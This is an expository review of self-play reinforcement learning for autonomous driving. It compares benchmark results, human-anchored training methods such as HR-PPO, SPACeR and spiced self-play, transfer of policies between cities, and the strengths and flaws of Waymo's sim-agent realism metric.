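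In one experiment, the benefit came from extra examples that recordings can't supply, because the teacher could produce paths to different goals in the same scene. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of camera-based planning, a small version of the student scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from the teacher's. Adding the teacher's paths to other goals raised the score to 94.41.

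The full-sized student, with additional training scenes from simulation, scores 95.3 on NAVSIM's standard test, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. Xiaomi presents this as surpassing the human. The components show how it did so:

| NAVSIM component | Human driver | DriveZero, extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays on the road | 100 | 99.4 |
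| Keeps clear of imminent collisions | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |

DriveZero beats the human driver only on progress, and it has collisions and road departures where the human has none. The report illustrates its advantage with scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. Some of those drivers may have been waiting for something the benchmark didn't record. NAVSIM also scores only one four-second plan at a time, and the other road users don't respond to it.

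HUGSIM is a stricter test because the camera-based planner drives in closed loop through photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. DriveZero scores 46.6 out of 100 there, above the previous best of 38.5, but completes only 54.5% of the route on average. It scores 81.9 on the easy scenarios and 24.7 on the hard ones.

Xiaomi's student never drives during training, so one would expect it to drift as imitation-trained policies do. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* addresses this by having copies of its student control every vehicle in a simplified visual simulator, while the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from wherever the student has ended up. A final stage adapts the student's vision to real images. This planner scored 50.1 on NAVSIM's harder test, and DriveZero scored 51.5 without the extra scenes. These scores show no clear advantage from driving during training,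 but the two systems differ in so many other ways, including their vision networks, that the comparison is weak evidence.

In the latest results, from October 2026, *TerraTransfer++* describes a camera-only planner distilled from a self-play teacher. It scores 95.5 on the standard NAVSIM test and 59.4 on the harder one, where DriveZero scores 57.1 with its extra scenes. Training aligns the planner's internal representations with the teacher's, so that scenes represented similarly in the teacher are also represented similarly in the planner. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TerraTransfer* that a related planner responds conservatively and often fails to complete the route in HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, where other vehicles may actively drive into its car.

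### On real roads

Xiaomi reports that its DriveRL policy has run on a small fleet of vehicles in real traffic, including a crowded urban road where it controlled the car in closed loop. The vehicles used the object-list policy rather than the camera-only student, so the car's own software detected other road users and built the local map. The team trained this version with self-play, although self-play had not helped on nuPlan, because they believe that IDM and replayed cars do not respond as real drivers do.

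The company's evidence is a short description and a video. It doesn't report the distance driven, how many times a human took over, or a comparison with a version trained without self-play. The trial shows that such a policy can control a car among people, but not how often it fails.

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes training simulated drivers through self-play and then using their traffic to train its truck software. The software also learns from more than 7 million miles of human driving. Engineers can deliberately make the traffic harder, for instance by ordering 60% of the agents to change lanes at the same time. A separate safety layer checks the software's proposed paths for collisions before the truck follows one. PlusAI writes that the truck's safety "is now moving beyond human capability", but gives no figures for this and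 no on-road results for a self-play policy.

Perception is the largest remaining obstacle. On NAVSIM's standard test, Xiaomi's teacher, which is given exact positions, has an at-fault collision in about 0.2% of scenes, compared with about 1% for the camera-only student without the extra scenes. For the road trial, the team mixed recorded errors from the car's own detection software into the training data so that the policy would learn to drive with inaccurate detections. TerraZero's simulation has no cameras or laser scanners, and Wu and colleagues leave tests on real vehicles to future work.

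Simulated cars also differ physically from real ones, and Wu and colleagues list tyre friction, suspension and air resistance as gaps that randomising the simulated vehicle only partly closes. One way round this is to let the policy drive a virtual car and make the real one follow it. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test in which a real vehicle stayed close to its virtual counterpart with no further training of the policy. The method hasn't been tested at higher speeds or off-road. It also can't correct a policy that has misjudged another driver, because it only makes the car go where the policy intended.

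Delay makes the other two problems worse. A simulated car can respond as soon as its policy chooses an action, but real brakes take time to build up force. DriveRL's simulator therefore includes a lag, with a time constant of 0.2 s for acceleration and 0.05 s for steering. At 15 m/s, the acceleration lag adds almost 3 m to the stopping distance. If a policy decides only every 0.3 s, as GIGAFLOW's does, and a hazard appears just after a decision, the car can travel up to another 4.5 m before the policy responds. Detection software adds further delay before the policy receives any information about the hazard.

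## Driving conventions people do not share, and training anchored to human data

A car with good sensors and quick brakes can still crash if it and the other driver each act as if the other will wait. A convention, such as a rule for who goes first, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone shares it. Self-play produces conventions shared by copies of one policy, but nothing in the training makes them match the ones people use.

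### Two workable rules for a narrow gap

Suppose roadworks leave room for one car, and two cars reach the gap side by side. Using the payoffs from the earlier merge, each driver gets −10 if both go and 0 if both wait. If only one goes, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 1.

As at the merge, there are two stable outcomes, and either can become a rule: the car on the right always goes, or the car on the left always does. A driver who arrives on each side half the time averages 1.5 under either rule, as long as everyone follows the same one.

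Now put a policy that learned "the car on the right goes" among people who learned the reverse:

| Position of the learned car | Learned car | Person | Result | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | goes | goes | crash | −10 |
| left | waits | waits | stall | 0 |

Half the meetings end in a crash and half in a stall, for an average of −5. The policy's training score would not reveal this, because every partner it met in training followed the same rule it did.

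A driver who always waited would average 0.5 among these people and avoid the crashes without knowing the convention, but half the meetings would end in a standstill. On a real road, drivers can also brake when they see the other car move, so far fewer than half of such meetings would end in a crash. But trained policies do differ from people in who goes first. At the Tartu team's junctions, the car with priority under traffic law gave way in 59% of encounters.

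### Partners from another training run

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, showed that separate self-play runs can settle on different conventions. Ten agents moved around a small grid of streets. Each saw only its surroundings, earned 1 for every goal it reached and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Of 20 groups trained from scratch, some learned to keep left and others to keep right, since the reward did not favor either side. Agents collected much less reward when placed in a group with the other convention than they had in their own.

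They then gave a learner 20 observations of the group it was going to join, two for each of the ten agents. Each observation paired a situation with the action the agent took in it. A new term in the training objective favoured policies that made those actions probable. This was enough for self-play to find the right convention, although 20 observations are far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone.

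So little data can be enough because self-play already narrows the possibilities to a few stable conventions, and the observations only have to steer it to one of them. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as a larger "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches a given convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that observations enlarge this set in games where following a convention earns more reward the more closely others follow it. The argument depends on the group being joined already playing an equilibrium. Human drivers may not be, at least under a simulator's reward.

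Researchers can detect incompatible conventions by cross-play, pairing agents with partners they did not train with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues did this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents from one method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same method. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play the second.

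Their remedy, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Pairs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and separately trained pairs settle on different ones. In other-play, the program shuffles the interchangeable levers separately for each player during training. If the agents choose among the nine, they then match only a ninth of the time, so they learn to choose the lever worth 0.9.

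In Hanabi, where the card colours are interchangeable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

At the narrow gap, other-play would swap left and right at random, so neither "right goes" nor "left goes" would survive training. "The nearer car goes" and "the faster car goes" would both survive, so two separately trained groups could still disagree. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that other-play has this weakness in general, because it does not consistently break ties between equally good but incompatible solutions. They also prove that adding a tie-breaking rule makes other-play optimal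 for the formal problem, but they conclude that the problem itself is badly posed, since the research set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Other-play also assumes that the strangers were trained in the same kind of way. Human drivers already have conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, that a policy cannot work out from the road's symmetries. To fit in with them, it needs some evidence of what they do, and Lerer and Peysakhovich's approach uses evidence of this kind.

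### Why learned drivers hurry

Self-play drivers also differ from people in ways unrelated to conventions, most visibly in speed. The discounting that makes agents impatient at red lights also makes them hurry everywhere else, because a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^t$.

The effect is large in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, which introduces spiced self-play. The discount factor is 0.99 and a step lasts 0.1 s. Agents trained without human data completed their episodes in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents trained with it. Arriving at step 38 is worth $0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$ and arriving at step 64 is worth $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$, so saving 2.6 seconds adds about 0.16 to the return. The penalty for a crash is 1. If the crash would happen halfway through the faster trip, hurrying raises the expected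 return as long as it adds less than about ten percentage points to the chance of crashing.

A policy driving among copies of itself can hurry with far less of that risk, because the other cars have learned to expect fast traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) make a similar point about distance in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Agents surrounded by copies may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow, which becomes dangerous only when a person is driving the next car.

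Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACER* that simulators often remove a car once it reaches its goal. This encourages unnatural acceleration and makes the scene easier over time because fewer cars remain.

The spiced self-play team contrasts this with human drivers, who want to arrive on time but don't usually try to arrive as early as possible. A designer can slow the agents down with a speed limit or a penalty for harsh acceleration, as in GIGAFLOW's reward, but neither determines which of two drivers should go first at a narrow gap.

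### Pulling self-play towards human driving

An anchor policy, fitted to recorded human driving, addresses both problems. In spiced self-play, training with one works in three steps:

1. **Fit the anchor.** For every 0.1 s of a recorded trip, a program works out which of the simulator's actions would have produced the recorded movement. A neural network then learns to predict that action from what the driver could observe.
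2. **Freeze it.** The anchor's parameters stay fixed from then on, so it can't drift along with the agents.
3. **Train by self-play with a penalty.** A new policy starts from random behaviour and learns with PPO. In every situation the agents get into, the program compares the policy's action probabilities with the anchor's and penalises the difference.

The training program minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

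where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the anchor waits at the narrow gap with probability 80% and goes with probability 20%:

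| Policy's probability of waiting | KL divergence | Penalty with λ = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 3.19 | 0.24 |

The penalty is tiny when the policy differs modestly from the anchor and steep when the policy almost never does what people usually do. The reward can outweigh the penalty where the anchor makes a clear mistake, such as steering off the road. Where the options earn the same reward, as the two rules at the gap do, even a small penalty can determine which one the policy learns.

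The penalty also depends on the order of the two policies in the divergence. Suppose people pass an obstacle equally often on the left and the right, and a policy always passes on the left. With the anchor first, as in the formula, the penalty is infinite because people sometimes pass on the right and the policy never does. With the policy first, the penalty is only 0.69 because people also pass on the left. It would be infinite only if the policy did something people never do.

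### From 200 scenes to a large reference model

Cornelisse and Vinitsky were the first to try this kind of training in driving. Their method, human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), used 30 minutes of recorded driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of nine-second traffic scenes. Agents trained in 200 of these scenes, and their only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene.

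The agents were tested in 10,000 other scenes. In one test the policy drove every car, and in the other it drove one car while the rest replayed human recordings. The table gives the share of cars that collided.

| Policy | Policy drives every car | Other cars replay recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| The anchor by itself | 14.1% | 14.4% |

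When the other cars replayed human recordings instead of being copies of the policy, the collision rate tripled for ordinary self-play and slightly more than doubled for HR-PPO. In replayed traffic, HR-PPO collided about as often as the policy it was anchored to, but it reached its goal 76% of the time, compared with 44% for the anchor. On the training scenes, ordinary self-play and HR-PPO differed most where paths crossed. In those scenes, 40 to 65% of the self-play cars collided, while HR-PPO's rate stayed close to its rate among copies.

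Part of that gap comes from replay rather than from conventions, because the replayed cars left room for a human driver moving at human speed. A policy that arrives two seconds early meets traffic that did not make room for it, so any method that slows the policy to a human pace will do better in this test. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that replay is an imperfect proxy and suggest cross-play between training runs, IDM traffic, or people driving in virtual reality as alternatives.

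In board games, where the rules define the true reward, researchers had earlier used KL penalties to make agents play more like people. Nobody knows the true reward for human driving, so the anchor has to stand in for everything the simulator's reward leaves out, such as keeping a polite distance. It isn't clear that a KL penalty can do this.

SPACeR, the method of Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, uses a far more capable anchor, a large imitation model of the same type as SMART, trained on the full Waymo dataset. During training this model observes the entire scene, while each self-play agent observes only what lies within 50 m. The model influences the agents through a KL penalty, with the policy as the first argument, and an extra reward for each action to which the model assigns high probability.

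Most of the benefit came from the KL penalty. Chang and colleagues measured the average distance between the simulated cars and the recorded ones, using the closest of 32 attempts at each scene. It was 14.4 m with the task reward alone, 4.1 m with the goal reward and the KL penalty, and 21.1 m with the goal reward and the likelihood reward but no KL penalty. Rewarding only the most probable actions made the agents less varied, although there is often more than one normal way to drive. With the anchor in place, the team could remove the goal reward, which was the main incentive to hurry.

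The finished policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the strongest imitation model in the comparison. It simulated 212 scenes a second on one GPU, compared with 22.5 for that model. But someone first has to train the large model, and running it while training the policy takes so much compute that SPACeR was limited to a billion steps. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists replayed recordings throughout. The spiced self-play team objects that this adds a second source of human behaviour to training, so the experiments can't show how much the anchor contributed.

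### Thirty minutes of data and 63 years of practice

Spiced self-play returns to a small anchor and trains for many more steps. HR-PPO trained for 140 million steps because its simulator ran at only about 2,000 steps a second. Spiced self-play trains for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. To find out how much data the method needs, the team fitted separate anchors to 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.

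In the main test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 unfamiliar Waymo scenes while the other road users followed recorded human trajectories. A collision counted as at-fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it. The comparison included SMART, trained on the same small amounts of data, and a version trained on the full 52 days.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with no incident |
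|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

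Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on 52 days of data. The comparison in the last column is unfair to SMART because it has to predict where a car is going, while the self-play agents receive the recorded driver's final position as their goal. Knowing the destination may also help the agents avoid collisions.

Other measurements weaken this result. The total collision rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, because the rate of collisions that were not the policy's fault roughly doubled, from 0.6% to 1.3%. The anchored cars drive more slowly, so replayed cars, which can't brake for them, probably hit them from behind more often. The share of cars that left the road also rose, from 0.6% to 1.4%. Some of that rise may be a measurement flaw, since the recorded human trips leave the road in 1.2% of scenes when converted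 into the simulator's actions. Overall, the anchored and unanchored policies completed almost exactly the same share of trips without incident.

The crashes became milder. For every at-fault crash, the team calculated how much the impact changed the speed of the policy's own car, a common predictor of injury to its occupants. If two cars of equal weight collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each changes speed by about 5.5 m/s.

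| At-fault crashes | Without an anchor | With an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Average change in speed | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Largest change in speed | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Share above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 23.3% | 2.0% |

There were so few crashes that the final 2.0% represents about one, but the drop from nearly a quarter is too large to be chance. The measure covers only the occupants of the policy's car. By the team's formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s changes speed by about 0.5 m/s, so the crash would count among the mildest in the table.

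The anchored cars also followed the recorded drivers more closely. Unanchored cars were on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the recorded car along its path and 2.4 m to the side, so most of their error was in timing, which fits the shorter episodes. Anchoring reduced these errors to 5.6 m and 1.3 m. In the team's videos, the anchored cars keep longer following distances, cut in less, and yield at junctions.

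### The 200 hardest scenes

In most Waymo scenes, the recorded car hardly interacts with other road users. The team therefore selected the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed the paths of others most often, and ran each policy through each of these scenes ten times. It repeated the test with IDM controlling the other cars.

| Method | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | All collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic |
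|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 hours | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7% | 5.4% | not tested |

The paper's main text says that the anchored policies still beat both baselines by the same margins. The results support this for unanchored self-play but not for SMART. The 30-minute policy had less than half of SMART's at-fault rate in ordinary scenes, but here the two rates are about equal, and SMART has fewer collisions overall. The reported standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points are probably too small, because ten runs through the same scene are likely to end in similar ways.

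The anchor also helped less in traffic that reacts. Among IDM cars, it reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the share of trips completed without incident stayed at 89%. This suggests that part of the anchor's advantage in replayed traffic comes from matching the recorded driver's timing. It doesn't show that the anchor fails to help among real drivers, because IDM cars are poor substitutes for people at a junction.

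In another of the team's experiments, some agents trained only among replayed cars, without copies of themselves. In the ordinary replay test they had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, a lower rate than any policy in the main table. When they drove every car, the rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2%. An agent can therefore do very well in replayed traffic without having learned to deal with cars that respond to it.

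The team names three limits of its work. Collision rates in tight encounters are still too high, probably because nine-second scenes rarely contain one and the agents get little practice. Replayed and IDM cars are only proxies for people, so performance on real roads is an open question. The team also doesn't fully understand how the anchor works or how good it has to be. By itself, the 30-minute anchor completes only 37% of trips among replayed cars without incident, yet the policy it guides completes 97%. To improve the results, the team proposes practising more often on difficult scenes, making some agents blind to others, and sometimes letting the anchor drive the other cars.

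The anchors learned only from the car that made each recording, because its position data are the most accurate, and an expert driver was at the wheel. The simulated traffic therefore takes on the style of professional test drivers, who are likely to be more careful than the public.

### The case for no human data and the case for more

Developers who train without human data argue that anchoring a policy to it limits self-play. Wu and colleagues, whose TerraZero uses no demonstrations, write that HR-PPO ties agents to recorded driving and so restricts exploration, and that SPACeR needs a separate reference model. On this view, enough variety in training prepares a policy for any partner, including a human one. GIGAFLOW's strong scores on benchmarks full of replayed and IDM cars support the argument, since its policy had trained with neither.

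However, randomisation mostly varies how strongly each driver avoids crashes. All the drivers still run the same network, so they may differ in boldness but share one way of deciding who goes first. A policy trained like this can protect itself against unfamiliar drivers by waiting, like the cautious driver at the gap who never crashes but often gets stuck. That may be good enough for a planner, but it is a much bigger problem for simulated road users meant to represent people, because a vehicle under test could come to depend on others giving way when real drivers wouldn't. TerraZero's scripted cars don't share the policy's habits, but they follow rules written by engineers.

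The opposite position is to keep imitation as the main source of learning and use reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes. Recordings contain human conventions directly, and the 52-day SMART model has the highest realism score in the spiced self-play study and draws level in the hardest scenes. A company with millions of recorded miles also gains little from a method that needs only 30 minutes of recordings. The main weakness of imitation appears when the model controls every car. SMART's cars then collided with one another in 6.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the 30-minute spiced policy, which is a serious drawback in a simulator meant to test another system's driving.

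The experiments so far don't settle whether anchoring agents to human data works better than randomising their driving styles. In the spiced self-play study, the agents without an anchor had only the sparse reward, without GIGAFLOW's other penalties or its varied driving styles. The study shows that adding 30 minutes of human data works better than the sparse reward alone, but it doesn't compare the anchor with a carefully designed reward. Training agents on GIGAFLOW's full recipe with and without an anchor would test this directly.

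The "30 minutes" figure also excludes the 50,000 recorded scenes, totaling 125 hours, that supplied the agents' starting positions and goals. The evidence for anchoring comes from a small group of researchers. Cornelisse is an author of both the HR-PPO and spiced self-play papers, and Kevin Joseph is an author of both the SPACeR and spiced self-play papers.

### Taking an anchor to another city

An anchor fitted in one city could carry the wrong driving habits to another. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. A policy trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its goal in only 42% of Singapore scenes.

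The team then built a simulated Singapore from a lane map, speed limits and traffic density, without any recordings of local driving. A simple program placed cars and goals along the lanes. The policy started as a copy of the Boston imitator and trained by self-play for a billion steps, with a KL penalty for diverging from it. Its success rate in Singapore rose to between 87 and 94%, depending on which saved version the team tested. A policy trained by imitation on 3,200 Singapore scenes reached 55%.

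The anchor came from right-hand traffic, but the adapted policy learned to drive on the left. As with TerraZero, the map's lanes favoured the correct side, and the penalty for hitting oncoming traffic could outweigh the anchor. In the reverse case, an imitation policy trained in Singapore steered left in Boston and hit another car head-on. After self-play on the Boston map, every car in the same scene kept right.

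Most of the improvement came from adapting to the local roads. In Singapore, failures involving leaving the road fell from 36.0% of trips to 0.9%, timeouts from 20.5% to 6.5%, and failures involving collisions from 3.9% to 0.7%. Self-play on Boston's map instead of Singapore's produced a much smaller gain.

Policies trained from scratch on the Singapore map, without the anchor, still reached their goals almost every time, but they moved less like people. In spiced self-play, the anchor also changed how policies drove much more than the share of trips they completed.

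Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map, but their main test could hardly have detected its effects. The adapted policy drove every moving car, so a high success rate shows that it can coordinate with itself on Singapore's roads. A version also trained on the 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes, about eight hours of traffic, did only modestly better. That comparison may understate the value of local data, because the test included no local drivers.

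## Measuring whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic

Researchers test whether simulated drivers behave like human ones by comparing them with recordings of real traffic. They mostly use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), which the robotaxi company Waymo launched in 2023 and which is the source of the realism scores in earlier sections. Wang and colleagues, who trained the Singapore policy, preferred WOSAC to nuPlan's score because WOSAC measures how closely a range of behaviour matches what people do, while nuPlan mostly checks whether a car has crossed some threshold.

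### How the realism score works

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, set out to encourage traffic that lies between replayed cars, which never give way, and IDM cars, which they consider too accommodating. All of them worked at Waymo. Their test has four steps:

1. A model receives a map and 1.1 s of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.
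2. It simulates the next 8 s in steps of 0.1 s, looking at the updated scene before each step. It does this 32 times.
3. For each road user, a program calculates features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and works out how probable the recorded values are, judging by the 32 simulations.
4. The program combines these likelihoods into a weighted average.

Each starting situation has only one recorded future, although the driver could reasonably have done several things. The program therefore doesn't measure how far the simulation strayed from the recording. It measures how often the simulated driver did the kind of thing the real one did. For most features it pools a road user's values from all 32 runs and all time steps into a histogram $p$, and calculates

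$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the recorded value at step $t$. Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 4 s and then drives at 8 m/s for 4 s. A simulator that copied it exactly in all 32 runs would put half the pooled speeds in one bin and half in another, so its likelihood for speed would be only 0.5. This is why even the recordings fall short of 1.

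Collisions and leaving the road are scored differently, because each run counts as yes or no. If the recorded car did not crash and the simulated one crashes in 8 of 32 runs, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is 0.75.

In the 2024 edition, the kinematic features (linear and angular speed and acceleration) have a combined weight of 0.20. The interactive features (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision) have 0.45, and the map features (leaving the road and distance to its edge) have 0.35.

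### What a parked car scores

Wu and colleagues tested TerraZero under the 2023 edition, alongside published results for GIGAFLOW and some very crude policies. The last column gives the likelihood for speed alone.

| Policy, 2023 edition | Realism score | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| random movement | 0.155 | 0.00 |
| straight on at the last recorded speed, with some noise | 0.324 | 0.16 |
| standing still | 0.501 | 0.04 |
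| GIGAFLOW | 0.619 | 0.26 |
| TerraZero | 0.632 | 0.27 |
| the recorded humans | 0.722 | 0.56 |

A policy that never moves scores 0.501. It seldom leaves the road, so its likelihood on that measure is 0.86. Most road users are hardly turning at any given moment, so it also does nearly as well as the recorded humans on turning speed. It scores much higher than a policy that always drives straight ahead, which leaves the road at the first bend.

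Useful scores in this edition therefore run from about 0.50 to 0.72. GIGAFLOW scores a little over halfway up that range and TerraZero about three-fifths of the way. The 0.013 difference between them means little, especially because a scripted controller moved the pedestrians in GIGAFLOW's test. Speed is the bigger problem for both. Their speed likelihoods are less than half that of the recorded humans, as one would expect of drivers that learned to go fast.

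### Fewer collisions and greater likeness

The 2024 results for vehicles include methods that use human data. Chang and colleagues measured every policy in the table except TerraZero, which Wu and colleagues tested on the same scenes. CAT-K is a version of SMART trained further in closed loop, where it learns to return to the recorded path. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded car in the closest of the 32 runs.

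| Policy, 2024 edition, vehicles only | Realism score | Kinematic part | Collision rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 0.450 | 0.170 | 1.84 m |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.060 | 1.47 m |
| plain self-play | 0.710 | 0.327 | 0.038 | 12.73 m |
| HR-PPO (self-play, small anchor) | 0.716 | 0.341 | 0.044 | 12.25 m |
| SPACeR (self-play, large anchor) | 0.741 | 0.411 | 0.036 | 4.10 m |
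| TerraZero (self-play, no human data) | 0.740 | 0.412 | 0.006 | 6.07 m |

SMART's cars collide more than four times as often as those of plain self-play, yet SMART scores 0.010 higher because its advantage of about 0.025 in the kinematic features outweighs what it loses through collisions. The two scores are nearly tied, since the figure for plain self-play has an error of about 0.01. Chang and colleagues also used a small SMART model, trained with a vocabulary of only 200 pieces of motion, so its collision rate of 0.170 probably overstates how often a full-sized version crashes.

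SPACeR and TerraZero have nearly the same realism score, but SPACeR's cars collide six times as often. TerraZero's cars also leave the road less often (3.7% of cases versus 5.6%), yet TerraZero scores lower on map features (0.853 versus 0.880).

Likeness to real traffic and safety are separate properties, which helps explain these results. Parked cars, for example, avoid nearly all collisions but don't resemble traffic. An imitation model gets a driver's speed roughly right, but in a tight gap a small error can cause a crash. A self-play driver loses reward for every crash, so it learns to avoid crashes by any available means, including ones people wouldn't use.

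A simulated driver can also lose points for a sensible choice. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded car turns into a car park while their simulated car goes straight on. The simulated car never crosses the kerb, but its map score is low because the recorded driver did something that the simulated driver never did.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the full 2024 test set for SUMO, a simulator that uses hand-written rules. This score is not directly comparable with those in the table above, which covers only vehicles in selected scenes.

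### Pedestrians and cyclists

TerraZero ties with SPACeR on vehicles but scores lower on pedestrians and cyclists in the same 2024 test. SPACeR scores 0.729, TerraZero 0.688, HR-PPO 0.668 and plain self-play 0.648. The map features account for about half of the gap between TerraZero and SPACeR. Part of the gap may come from differences in training, because SPACeR's figures are from a separate training run for pedestrians and cyclists, while a single TerraZero policy controls all road users.

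The anchor appears to matter a great deal for pedestrians and cyclists. Without the KL penalty, SPACeR's score for them falls from 0.729 to 0.607, and the average distance between its closest run and the recording rises from 2.1 m to 12.8 m. A likely reason is that lanes determine most of what a driver does, whereas a pedestrian can reach a destination by many routes and at many speeds, and neither the map nor the reward indicates which ones people prefer.

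The score also works less well for pedestrians than for vehicles. Chang and colleagues point out that its collision and off-road features were designed for vehicles and don't measure whether pedestrians stay on the sidewalk or use crosswalks.

### The current edition

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page ranks entries under the 2025 edition, which adds a feature for red-light violations and changes which road users count towards time to collision. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but researchers can still submit to the leaderboard.

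Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the current feature weights. Collisions and leaving the road count for 0.25 each, distance to the nearest object and time to collision for 0.10 each, and the other six features for 0.05 each. Their model, SMART-R1, ranked first when they submitted it, with a score of 0.7858. The eight leading methods they compare score between 0.7814 and 0.7858. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), whose model scores 0.7145, reports that imitation models still dominate the top places. Wu and colleagues tested TerraZero only under the two earlier editions, so it is not in this ranking.

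Scores from different editions of Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark can't be compared. A baseline car that drives straight ahead at constant speed scored 0.287 in the 2023 paper and 0.3985 under the 2025 edition, although it had hardly changed. Even the 2023 results exist in two versions, because Waymo corrected its collision and off-road calculations that December and kept the old ranking on its *Sim Agents (v0)* page. It later smoothed its speed estimates and began representing road users as rounded shapes instead of boxes. *RLFTSim* (2026) partly avoids the problem by recalculating older results with the 2025 weights, but it has to assume that every older model scores perfectly on obeying traffic lights.

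SMART-R1 and RLFTSim both use the realism score as a training reward, so any flaw in the score can end up in the simulated traffic.

### Should simulated drivers copy recorded mistakes?

The most detailed criticism is Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Cornelisse has a stake in the matter, having helped develop HR-PPO and spiced self-play, which score below the best imitation models. But the experiments are simple and their code is public.

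The first used scenes with no recorded collisions or road departures. Copying the human trajectories 32 times scored 0.820, the highest achievable on those scenes. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs cut the score to 0.57. Filling a single run with collisions at every time step barely changed the 0.820, because that run counts as only one bad run out of 32, so the score can't distinguish a brief scrape from continuous collisions.

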